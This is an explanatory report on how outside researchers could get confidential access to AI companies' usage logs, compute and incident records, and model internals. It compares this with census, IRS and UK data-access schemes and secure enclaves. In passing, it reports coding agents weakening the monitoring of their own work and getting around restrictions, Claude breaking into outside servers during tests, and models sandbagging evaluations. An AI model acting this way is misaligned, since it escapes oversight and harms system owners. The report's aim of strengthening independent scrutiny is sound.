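# Confidential researcher access to frontier AI company data

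## What AI companies hold and what must stay secret

Confidential researcher access lets outsiders study records that an organisation cannot or will not publish. National statistics offices have given economists this kind of access to census and tax records for decades. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began trying small programmes of their own in 2026. The companies' records show how people use the models, how much computing power went into them, what has gone wrong and what happens inside the networks. Much of this is private, commercially valuable or dangerous to publish.

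AI companies sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, for example by writing code, running programs and filling in forms. The companies' records could settle, among other questions, how many times per million sessions an agent gets around a restriction that someone has placed on it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by outside researchers, used an AI judge to read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or 19,000 per million, an agent had seriously weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in a document on its model Mythos 5.1 that one class of unwanted agent actions turned up in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or under 100 per million.

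The two rates differ by a factor of at least 190, yet they could describe much the same behaviour. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session may contain hundreds. If the average session had 190 completions, and no session had more than one unwanted action, then 100 unwanted actions per million completions would mean that 1.9% of sessions contained one. Outsiders can't do this conversion properly because they don't know how long the sessions are, which completions the company monitors, or how its definition of an unwanted action compares with the researchers'. The public sessions are also not a random sample.

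### Four kinds of records

Usage logs are stored conversations and agent sessions, along with details such as the time, the model version and whether the model refused. Social scientists, economists and policymakers want them, chiefly to learn which feared harms actually happen. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives an example. Researchers had found that chatbots gave people wrong polling places and election rules, and shortly afterwards Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions. Whether that protected voters from bad information or cut them off from useful information depends on how many people were asking Gemini about elections and what they asked, which Google had in its logs. Logs also reveal harms that no one thought to test for. But they can't always show what a user intends, since a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill looks the same whether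 it comes from a freelancer or a fraudster.

Public substitutes for company data are small. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo) describes the AI Observatory, which pooled seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It has 85,633 exchanges from about 5,000 people. ChatGPT passed a billion messages a day within two years of its release (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so the Observatory amounts to roughly ten seconds of ChatGPT traffic. The Gazette article is about a study that used internal data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and estimated that about a tenth of the world's adults use ChatGPT. The study began when OpenAI's chief economist proposed a joint paper to the Harvard economist David Deming, who was presenting his research at the company. Such invitations can produce good research, but other researchers cannot apply for them.

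Compute and training records show how much computing power a company used for each model and what data the model learned from. Forecasters want the compute figures to estimate how fast AI is advancing and what drives it. Researchers who study bias or copying want the training data. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the leading developers withheld training data because of legal risk, reputational risk and competition. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested their models and on which datasets, but it gives outside researchers no right to see what the developers hold.

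Incident records describe failures such as leaks, break-ins and agents acting without permission. Safety researchers want to know what caused these failures, and insurers need to know how often they happen to price policies. The best argument for giving outsiders access to these records comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes how preparing files for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. Later, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, its staff found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, a search no outsider could have run, had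 Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

Model internals are the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), its activations (the values that pass through the network as it works), its gradients (measures of how a small change in each weight would change the result) and the checkpoints saved during training. Researchers who study how a model reaches an answer need some of these, as do evaluators who suspect that a model is hiding something. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to produce more deceptive answers and to underperform on purpose in tests, and answers alone are poor evidence against either. Outsiders' access can range from answers only to the weights themselves, and most academics have little more than answers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000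 academics free ChatGPT access* notes that even this large programme leaves out the weights and training data that people who study AI have asked for.

### Three kinds of secret

A company that declines to share a record may be protecting its users, its business or the public. Each of these aims calls for different precautions, and a measure that works for one can be useless for another.

The danger to users' privacy is re-identification, in which someone works out which person a supposedly anonymous record describes. The usual remedy is to remove names and publish only totals over many people. Publishing only totals doesn't protect commercial secrets such as a company's compute budget, which is already a total. Controlling who sees these secrets and where those people work next does help. Delaying disclosure sometimes helps too, because a training method loses value as rivals catch up.

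Hazardous information is any detail that could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not it identifies anybody. Publishing only totals doesn't make it safe either, because a method for defeating a model's safeguards is just as usable when a table attributes it to four thousand anonymous users as when it names one. Delaying publication helps with a software flaw that somebody can repair, but hardly at all with a step in making a weapon. Someone with the right expertise has to read the finding and judge it. The contracts for Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which outside teams studied its usage data, treated the three categories separately. They let Anthropic review findings for user privacy, for its own confidential information, for material that would help people break its usage rules, and for accuracy (Anthropic, 2026).

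One record can contain all three. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to collect filings from a government website. The agent reaches a login page, finds a flaw in the site's software and uses it to run commands on the server. The transcript now contains the names and finances of the bookkeeper's clients. It also contains the AI company's hidden instructions to the model and the model's raw reasoning, both of which a competitor would like to read, and working directions for breaking into a server that may still be vulnerable.

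The last part is plausible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and others in which it reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and for the same reason gave less detail than it otherwise would have. That decision is sensible, but without the exploit in the bookkeeper's transcript, a researcher can no longer judge what matters most, which is how hard the restriction was to get around.

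Information that would embarrass a company is easily mistaken for a commercial secret, but it is not a fourth kind of secret. Nicholas notes that companies may hesitate to share logs that show people using their products for unsavoury purposes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a source with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what a company regards as its crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. Such overlaps have led to arguments and redactions (passages removed from a report before publication).

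### The case for refusing and the case for asking

AI companies have serious reasons to keep some of their data secret. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages without expecting a stranger at a university to read it. Removing names does not help much when the details identify the person. Rivals could use a large enough set of stored answers to build an imitation of the model cheaply. Losing the weights would be worse, because a stolen copy cannot be recalled, and OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their restrictions on weights as a guard against misuse. Reuters reports that the companies also fear that embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company) could carry what they learn to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues, who campaign for more scrutiny, still accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, partly because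 criminals could use them to defeat safeguards.

Researchers counter that the public is being asked to take the companies' word. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on how people use their products, but "there is no independent source to corroborate it", as Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo. Anthropic describes the problem similarly, saying that the analyses companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, while the public datasets lean towards casual use. There is also a conflict of interest, because the firm that decides whether a model is safe enough to sell also earns money by selling it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Researchers can also point to outside checks by government institutes in Britain and the United States, which tested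 models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then addressed.

These two cases conflict less than one might expect. Most of the companies' reasons are arguments against giving out copies of raw records. They are much weaker arguments against letting a few vetted people work on the records under supervision, or against running an outsider's question on the data and returning the answer. The researchers' best argument, that a company should not be the only judge of its own conduct, requires only that some independent people see the evidence. Weights are the hardest case for compromise because a single leak is permanent. Hazardous findings are also difficult because supervision keeps them confidential, while the researcher's purpose is to publish.

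### Research, audit and inspection

Outsiders come to these records on three different errands. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% can serve to tell them apart.

An auditor checks whether a developer's figures are right. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit produces a judgement with a stated degree of confidence. The full report may go only to the board and perhaps a regulator, while the public gets a summary.

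A researcher may be less interested in the figure itself than in why agents get around restrictions, whether they do it more on long tasks, or whether every company's agents do it. The researcher picks the question, and the answer may reveal little about any one company. The answer has little value until the researcher publishes it with enough of the method for others to check.

An inspector works for a state and asks whether the company has broken a rule or the government should step in. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they returned (Fortune, 2026). The state need not share an inspector's findings with anyone else. The administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with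 a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In practice, auditing and published research can overlap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. METR had the kind of access an auditor has, but it published the result, with a statement that no redacted material was important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

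All three tasks need much the same safeguards: a way to decide whom to admit, a protected place to work, a log of who opened what, and a check on whatever leaves. A company that has built these for its auditors has done much of the work needed to admit researchers, but it has not settled who chooses the question, who can compel an answer, or who may publish.

### The Five Safes

Statisticians have a standard checklist for giving researchers access to microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than tables of totals. An AI company's usage logs are unusually revealing microdata. Britain's Office for National Statistics promoted an early version of the checklist with four parts, academic groups in Britain and the United States adopted it from 2005, and it had a fifth part by 2008. *The Five Safes* presents the parts as five questions, each with a fairly direct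 counterpart at an AI company.

| Part | The question | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A panel approves a study of how agents get around restrictions and rejects one that would profile particular customers. |
| Safe people | Will these users behave properly? | Researchers show who they are, what they can do and whether they have ties to a rival. |
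| Safe data | What could the records give away? | Staff remove names, passwords and working exploits from transcripts before outsiders see them. |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent misuse and mistakes? | Researchers use a secure enclave, a controlled physical or virtual workplace from which they cannot take data away. |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Output checking: a reviewer reads every table, model and text before it leaves the enclave. |

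Strictness in one part can make up for looseness in another. For example, full transcripts may be acceptable inside a locked enclave with a few carefully vetted users, while a table of broad totals may not need an enclave.

The checklist would work differently at an AI company than at a statistics office in two ways. First, output checkers at a statistics office look for results that identify a person or a firm, while those at an AI company would also have to recognise dangerous methods, which is a different skill. Second, the company would have a larger stake in the projects it approves. In the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, data owners approve projects that serve the public good. A statistics office has little to lose from what an economist discovers about wages, but an AI company that approves a study of its own agents is choosing who scrutinises it. Harrington and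 Vermeulen warned in 2024 that developers in this position can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business least.

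## Vetting people and projects

Two of the Five Safes, people and projects, require someone to decide which outsiders may see the records and which questions they may ask. The US Census Bureau has made these decisions about academics since it set up its Center for Economic Studies in 1982 (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*). The IRS and the British government have since created their own admission procedures.

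### One economist's route to census records

Suppose an economist at an American university wants to know whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer graduates. She can't find out from public tables, because she has to follow the same firms for years. The records she needs are available in the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms where approved researchers work on confidential government data. Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page listed 37 centers in February 2026, and the bureau now lists 40. One of the new centers opened in Pittsburgh in April, eight years after a local economist began campaigning for it, according to the Miami Herald's *How federal confidential data contribute to the 'public good'*.

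A researcher who wants to use confidential Census Bureau data starts by sending a two- or three-page outline to the administrator of her nearest research data centre, who helps her turn it into a full proposal over several drafts. The centre's director must also agree to host her. She then applies through a website shared by the 16 principal federal statistical agencies. In its *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the Census Bureau asks her to explain why public data isn't enough, write out her equations, and describe the results she hopes to take out of the centre. She may not use the data for commercial or regulatory purposes, and the bureau expects her to leave out policy recommendations. It refuses any project that could reveal people's party affiliation, and warns that it may turn down other sensitive topics.

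The oddest requirement comes from Title 13, the law that governs the census. It lets the Census Bureau swear in temporary staff to help with its own work, and outside researchers gain access as such staff. Our economist must therefore show that the "predominant purpose" of her research is likely to benefit the bureau's programmes. The guidelines list thirteen kinds of benefit, such as improving the quality of the data or the methods for collecting them. The bureau says most of its business records contain tax information, and for those records only nine of the thirteen count and she must provide at least two. Her estimates of graduate hiring may supply one. For the other, she could examine how many firms skip the survey's questions about AI and whether the answers agree with other sources. This is extra work for her, but it gives the bureau a closer check of its data than it routinely does.

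At least two subject specialists read the proposal. Other staff check that it fits the bureau's policies, that the data exist and that the results won't expose anyone. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* sets a twelve-week limit for these reviews, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must also review projects that use tax information. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* expects applications through the shared website to take 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if outside bodies must approve them. Slides from Georgetown FSRDC (2019), one of the centres, say census proposals take four to six months on average and 70% are approved.

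The government investigates the economist herself only after approval. She gives her fingerprints, completes training, and fills in an online form covering her past homes, foreign travel, education and jobs. An investigator from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency interviews her. The bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months. She doesn't have to be a US citizen, but she must have lived in the country for three of the past five years and have a US-based employer or university. If she later works abroad for three months or more, the bureau suspends her access.

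Finally she swears an oath and receives Special Sworn Status, which exposes her to the same penalties as a census employee. She could face a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both for disclosing confidential information, and her duty of secrecy lasts for life. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) says that nobody has a right to this status, however well qualified. She should expect to wait at least half a year between submission and her first day with the data.

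A researcher's costs depend heavily on where she works. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* page lists no direct charge for census data, but the institutions that host the centres may charge for access. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* page says that its own researchers currently pay nothing, while the customary rate is $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, or $45,000 to $60,000 over three years. Other agencies charge extra for their data. BEA, which calculates America's GDP, charges $7,644 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2026. A researcher who wants the Census Bureau to match her own list of people to its records should budget at least another $25,000 per dataset.

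### Tax records

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns confidential and lists the exceptions. One exception lets the IRS share some information with the Census Bureau for statistical work, which is why the economist's business records include tax data. A researcher who wants fuller tax records has to request them from the IRS through its Joint Statistical Research Program.

The IRS also gives outside researchers access by making them unpaid employees. Its *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* requires those who need the data to be US citizens, pass a background check and serve for up to two years at a time, under a contract between the IRS and their normal employer. Full-time students can make a similar arrangement through an academic adviser. The project must serve tax administration, which the IRS defines broadly enough to include studying how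 a tax policy affects households. An IRS employee then builds an extract containing only the data the project needs, and the researchers analyse it on IRS equipment. The IRS reviews their papers for confidential information but promises not to veto findings.

The programme is tiny, with almost 100 projects since 2012 by Johnson's count in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*. That is roughly eight a year for a country with well over 100 million taxpayers. Citizenship rules exclude some researchers, but the shortage of IRS staff limits the programme more, because every project needs employees to prepare the data, follow its progress and often help with the analysis. Before this year the IRS had invited proposals only in 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2023, according to its page *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program application window opening soon*.

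In 2025 the programme stopped. Layoffs and departures left too few staff to supervise even the projects the IRS had already approved. A federal hiring freeze then shut out the researchers, because they had to join the IRS on paper for their access to be legal. The IRS took applications again in September 2026, but it will not announce its choices until January 2027, and onboarding will start in February. Education researchers are worse off. In June 2026 the NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* carried a notice that the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new applications and reviewing pending ones.

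### Charles Littlejohn

The worst recent leak of American tax returns came from Charles Littlejohn, who had passed the government's checks. He worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with IRS contracts. He gave Donald Trump's tax records to *The New York Times* in 2019 and those of thousands of the country's richest people to the news organisation ProPublica in 2020. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The leak affected about 406,000 taxpayers, according to the Treasury, which cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen in January 2026.

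The IRS gives contractors access to taxpayer data only after a background investigation, which includes fingerprinting and a check that they have paid their own taxes, and it trains them in confidentiality rules. Littlejohn had also worked for Booz Allen before. None of this revealed his motive. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to get at Trump's returns, and he told the court he had believed he was serving the public. Investigators look for crimes, debts, lies and suspicious foreign ties, so an applicant with a clean record who thinks it his duty to break the rules will pass.

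The threat of prison didn't stop him either. The law, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 7213 Unauthorized disclosure of information*, makes such a leak a felony for contractors as well as employees, and he received the maximum sentence. Penalties work best on people who want to keep their careers and expect to get caught. They do little to deter somebody who has decided the leak is worth the punishment, and nothing to stop an honest researcher from publishing a table without noticing that it identifies someone.

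A more restricted working environment could have stopped Littlejohn. According to prosecutors, he ran broad searches to disguise his interest in Trump, got round the controls on large downloads by uploading the data to a private website, and kept copies on personal devices, including an iPod. A researcher in the IRS programme, working with a purpose-built extract instead of a searchable database, could not have looked up Trump's records. Vetting can reduce the number of careless or dishonest people who reach the data, but the next safeguards have to work even when one gets through.

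### Britain's accredited researchers

Britain requires less of researchers and makes more of the vetting decision public. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, public bodies can share records with accredited researchers once an approved organisation has removed the identifying details. The UK Statistics Authority separately accredits the researcher, the project and the organisation that runs the secure workplace.

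The UK Statistics Authority has proposed revised accreditation conditions, and its consultation on them closed in October 2026. Under the *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation document, researchers need either a degree with training in research methods or two years of applied research experience. They must also complete a course on handling data safely, sign a declaration and agree to be named on a public register. Beginners can work under the supervision of an accredited colleague. The conditions include an identity check, but not the kind of investigation into homes and travels that American applicants undergo. Accreditation lasts five years and covers any number of projects, although each project needs its own approval. Projects must be in the public good but do not have to benefit the statistics office.

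The organisations that run the secure workplaces check routine projects against an agreed list and send harder cases to a Research Accreditation Panel. The terms of reference in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) provide for an independent chair, at least six independent senior researchers and at least three representatives of government bodies that supply data. Members must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, withdraw from decisions that affect them. The panel publishes summaries of rejected applications, with reasons, and applicants can appeal if it broke its own procedures.

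The panel's power is limited, though, because the owner of the data should normally approve a project before the panel considers it. A government department that dislikes a proposal can therefore refuse it before any independent member has read it. An applicant who thinks the panel followed its procedures but reached the wrong decision cannot appeal.

### Who gets in

Critics of strict vetting say it gives the best data to people who already have the best jobs. Nagaraj and colleagues examined about 92,000 economics articles that researchers based in the United States published between 1991 and 2019. They found 589 that used confidential census data, written by researchers at 122 of the 342 institutions in the sample. Of these papers, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38% of the others. The difference remained after they controlled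 for field, year, seniority and number of co-authors. The gap was smaller for department rank: 42% of the census papers had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35% of the rest.

The critics are right about who uses the data, but the figures don't show that vetting is the cause. They cover only published papers, so they leave out people who were rejected or never applied. Successful economists may also be more interested in difficult data. If the background check were the main obstacle, it should have deterred applicants to every agency with data in the centres. Yet the Georgetown slides put approval at nearly 100% for the National Center for Health Statistics, which didn't require researchers to benefit the agency, and 70% for the Census Bureau, which weighed that benefit heavily. The two agencies' proposals also differed in other ways, so this only hints that the benefit test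 keeps researchers out.

The evidence on distance is stronger. An administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that a one-hour commute is enough to discourage a researcher from ever applying. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, an earlier paper by Nagaraj and Tranchero, used the gradual opening of new centres to measure the effect of having one nearby. It found that the centres increased the use of confidential data and helped researchers publish in leading journals. Money presumably matters too, since a researcher whose college belongs to no centre's consortium may have to find tens of thousands of dollars before starting. America's DataHub (2023) described a pilot to find ways of reaching users outside the research-intensive universities, with these cost barriers in mind.

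Researchers who are denied access to confidential data lose an advantage in publishing. Comparing papers by the same author, Nagaraj and colleagues found that those using confidential data were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal. The first researchers to study AI companies' records could gain a similar advantage, and a company that then treated publications as proof of competence would keep admitting the same people. Instead requiring a modest qualification and a course, as Britain does, would entrench them less. Paying the access fees of researchers whose universities can't would also help.

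### Vetting at an AI company

AI companies could copy much of this, and identity checks, training and project approval would transfer easily. But unlike a statistics office, an AI company has several competitors that would pay well for what visiting researchers know. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, concluded that risks to security and privacy make it necessary to vet researchers before they see some parts of an AI system.

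Working for a rival should normally rule a researcher out. Whether consulting for a rival or taking its grants should do so depends on which data the researcher would see. A professor who advises Google could probably study how Claude's users ask for medical advice without harming Anthropic, but shouldn't see Anthropic's plans for training its next model. Shareholdings need a separate rule, because someone who learns that a company is about to double its spending on chips could make money by trading shares without telling anyone. The Census Bureau's description of its background check mentions travel and references but not investments. An AI company should ask about investments, and forbid researchers to trade in affected shares while they have access and afterwards until the information is public.

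Ties to the company that holds the data are just as important, and the company has less reason to look for them. A researcher who depends on its grants, hopes for a job there or needs its permission for the next study has a motive to be less critical of it. Researchers should disclose these ties to whoever approves the project and again in the published paper.

Nationality is harder to vet for. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The government has already used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so a company might need a licence before a foreign researcher could examine the weights or technical details of a powerful one. Conversations about homework and unpaid bills don't raise the same concern. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign nationals,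 and a company that applied the strictest rule to all its records would exclude them without improving security. The Census Bureau already gives foreign nationals access to very private data under its residence rule, though the rule excludes researchers who live abroad.

A researcher may also join a rival lab after the study ends. The Census Bureau's lifelong oath works because a confidential tax figure is easy to recognise. It would be much harder to stop a rival's new employee from using what she remembers about which training method failed, or to prove later that she had used it. A company could ask researchers not to work for competitors for a year, but few young academics would accept, and courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuse to enforce such promises. It is more practical to keep valuable secrets from researchers who don't need them.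 For example, someone who studies how agents get around restrictions doesn't need to know the details of how they were trained.

A company also cannot threaten visiting researchers with the criminal penalties that the Census Bureau can. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, so the company's own secrets have some criminal protection. But a researcher who revealed a user's conversation about an illness would be more likely to face a lawsuit and lose her access than to be prosecuted. Users would therefore depend more on the other safeguards than census respondents do.

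### Who should decide

The easiest arrangement is for the company to choose who gets access, as Anthropic did with the partners for its 2026 pilot. That is reasonable for a small trial, but as a permanent rule it would let a company reject its critics without admitting why. The Census Bureau judges proposals partly by whether they help maintain public trust, and Britain's proposed rules allow the Authority to withdraw accreditation from a researcher who brings the scheme into disrepute. A company that adopted either criterion could use it against a researcher whose last paper embarrassed the company. The American benefit test would be worse, since it would require a study of Claude to help Anthropic.

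An independent panel should decide on applications, using a short published list of grounds for refusal: a false application, a serious conflict of interest, a past breach of confidentiality, a legal bar such as a missing export licence, or a project that is unsound or can't be carried out safely. Hostility to the company should not be a ground for refusal. Even a critic who is suing the company could take part if the rules kept the data out of the lawsuit, much as Title 13 limits census data to statistical uses. The company would still have good reason to insist on close supervision in that case.

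The company should still be able to object to the release of records that would help a competitor or expose a weakness in its security, since it knows which records those are. But it should object to the panel, in writing, after the panel has seen the application. Copying the British order, in which the data owner goes first, would restore the company's veto. Appeals would also have to cover the merits of a refusal, because a biased panel can follow every procedure correctly. Getting companies to accept these rules would be difficult, and the panel could only advise them unless its decisions were binding. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators already decide which researchers may demand data from the largest online platforms.

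A single panel could vet researchers for all the companies. Britain accredits a researcher once for five years, and US statistical agencies share an application form. Under a similar scheme for AI, a researcher at a small college would complete the identity check and training once instead of once per company. A company that objected to her would have to explain what the panel had missed.

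## Secure enclaves

Once a panel has approved a researcher, the organisation that holds the records can either send her a copy or require her to work on them where they are kept, in a secure enclave. The enclave can be a locked room or a computer system, but it has to prevent the kind of copying that let Charles Littlejohn store tax returns on an iPod.

### A project inside an enclave

Suppose a criminologist wants to study how coding agents get around restrictions, and an AI company agrees to let her use its transcripts. Enclaves for health and survey records already work much like this.

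The company's staff first remove names, email addresses and passwords, replace each account number with a made-up one, and leave out whatever the project doesn't need. Ideally, each project gets a different set of made-up numbers, so that a leak can be traced to the project it came from. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, traced a seller's screenshot to one research project using the identifiers it showed, according to an oversight report the charity published in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

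The criminologist then logs in from a device the company has approved, using a password and a code from her phone. The code keeps out a thief who has stolen her password, but not a colleague she gives both the password and the code.

Inside the enclave, the researcher has the transcripts and some statistical software but no internet connection. She can't email a file or paste text into a document on her own computer. If she needs a program that isn't installed, staff must inspect it first, because it could contain code that secretly sends data out. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* describes new controls on uploads from untrusted sources as well as on downloads.

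The system logs what the researcher opens and runs. Logs discourage theft and help investigators afterwards, but they rarely stop a theft in progress. The firm that runs UK Biobank's platform watched for unusual downloads, but could report them only after they had happened.

When the criminologist has results, she puts them in a folder and asks for their release. *Disclosure Review Policies and Procedures*, an older set of rules from America's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), required a review of all output before release and prohibited releasing anything in the form of a dataset. Results also had to match the researcher's proposal. This makes checking easier, but a researcher who finds something unexpected may have to ask permission to report it.

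### What researchers can see and take away

Enclaves differ mainly in how close they let the researcher get to the records.

| Arrangement | What she sees | What she can take away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data | Every record in the file | Everything | The owner can't be sure she has deleted it |
| Physical room | The records, on the owner's computers | Checked results and whatever she remembers | She has to travel |
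| Remote desktop | The records, on her own screen | Checked results and any photographs of the screen | Nobody can see who is at the keyboard |
| Code sent to the data | Artificial records and summary results | Checked results | She can't look into an odd case |

ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, offers some datasets as encrypted downloads and others through a remote desktop. For highly sensitive studies, researchers must travel to a secure room in Ann Arbor, according to ICPSR's *Access Mechanisms*. Staff in such a room can check who is sitting at the computer and keep phones out. But even an hour's commute can put researchers off, as happened with the census data centres.

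Julia Lane, an economist at the research organisation NORC, grew frustrated that researchers had to choose between travelling hundreds of miles and using data stripped of most of its value. In 2006 NORC opened its Data Enclave, which lets researchers work from their own desks on data that stays on NORC's computers. It has served more than 1,000 researchers and 100 clients, according to NORC's *Enclave Evolution*. Britain's Office for National Statistics has offered similar remote access through its Secure Research Service.

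OpenSAFELY doesn't let researchers see the patient records they study. The Bennett Institute at Oxford created it in 2020 to study the records of England's family doctors during the pandemic. Its engineers installed their software in the data centres of the companies that already held the records, rather than gathering them in a new database (Bennett Institute, *What is OpenSAFELY*, 2020).

A researcher using OpenSAFELY writes her code on dummy data and publishes it on GitHub, a website for sharing software. The system then runs the code on the real records, and she sees only summary results, mostly tables and graphs. The Bennett Institute (2025) also keeps a public log of every run, showing what the code did, when it ran and who requested it. NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley's *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic* reports that researchers had used the system for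 84 projects, with data on about 58 million people.

Even this design exposes a little patient data. A researcher debugging code may accidentally print a few patients' rows, without their names, into an error log, so OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* limits users to the last 10 kilobytes of each log. The developers who build the tools also need access to the underlying tables, though not to patients' names.

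The method works well for medical records because doctors enter much of the information in standard codes, so a program can count strokes without anyone reading the notes. It works less well when a researcher doesn't yet know what she is looking for, because she can't open individual records to find out why a result looks strange.

An AI company that ran researchers' code on its own transcripts would also have a conflict of interest. It could leave out embarrassing sessions, and a researcher who never saw the data could not tell. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, can prove which code ran, but an outside auditor would still have to confirm that the company had loaded all the records.

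### Artificial records and validation servers

Dummy data needs only to be realistic enough for the code to run. Synthetic data comes from a statistical model that learns the patterns in real records and generates artificial ones that resemble them. A researcher can also use it to get a rough answer before anyone runs her code on the real records.

The Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, has spent several years developing such a system with the IRS. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* describes its two parts: a public file of artificial tax returns and a validation server that runs researchers' code on the confidential returns. The Safe Data Technologies Project plans to limit basic access to the artificial file and let trusted researchers use the server too. In 2024, Mendonca, Miller and colleagues presented a working version of the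 server in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a tax credit for parents leads mothers to work more. She writes and debugs her program using the artificial returns, then submits it to the server to run on the real ones. She needs the real run because artificial data may lack patterns its makers didn't think to include. If they ignored how mothers' earnings change as children grow up, the artificial returns could show no effect where the real ones show a large one.

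The server's answer may not be exact either. Someone who asks many precise questions can combine the answers to work out individual records, so designers have considered adding random noise to the answers. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (Barrientos, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used IRS data and a public survey to test how much this would reduce accuracy. It applied differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

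The methods worked for simple statistics about one variable, such as average income, but did poorly at producing accurate regression estimates and confidence intervals. That is a serious problem for our economist, who needs a regression to separate the credit's effect from everything else that affects earnings, and a confidence interval to judge whether that effect could be due to chance. The inaccuracy comes from the noise, not from running the code remotely. A server whose staff checked every result by hand could give more accurate answers, but to fewer questions.

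### Leaks from UK Biobank

UK Biobank gave researchers copies of its data for twelve years. According to UK Biobank, downloading was the only feasible way to share so much data when it opened in 2012. It vetted the researchers, and their institutions signed a contract to protect the data and delete it when the project ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted it.

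Some copies leaked by accident when some researchers uploaded volunteers' data along with the code that scientific journals encourage them to publish. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove data, The Next Web reported.

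AI researchers can make the same mistake. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) is a study of nonexistent software packages that language models recommend. Criminals can create malicious packages with those names, so the researchers meant to keep their list private. They accidentally put it in their public code repository and took twelve weeks to notice. They had deleted it by November, but someone else's copy was still online.

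UK Biobank's worst incident involved its enclave. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records, one covering all 500,000 volunteers. It believes nobody bought the data.

UK Biobank had moved most research onto an online platform in 2024 and blocked downloads of its original files. But researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether those files contained volunteers' records. UK Biobank believes people altered the data before exporting it. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations.

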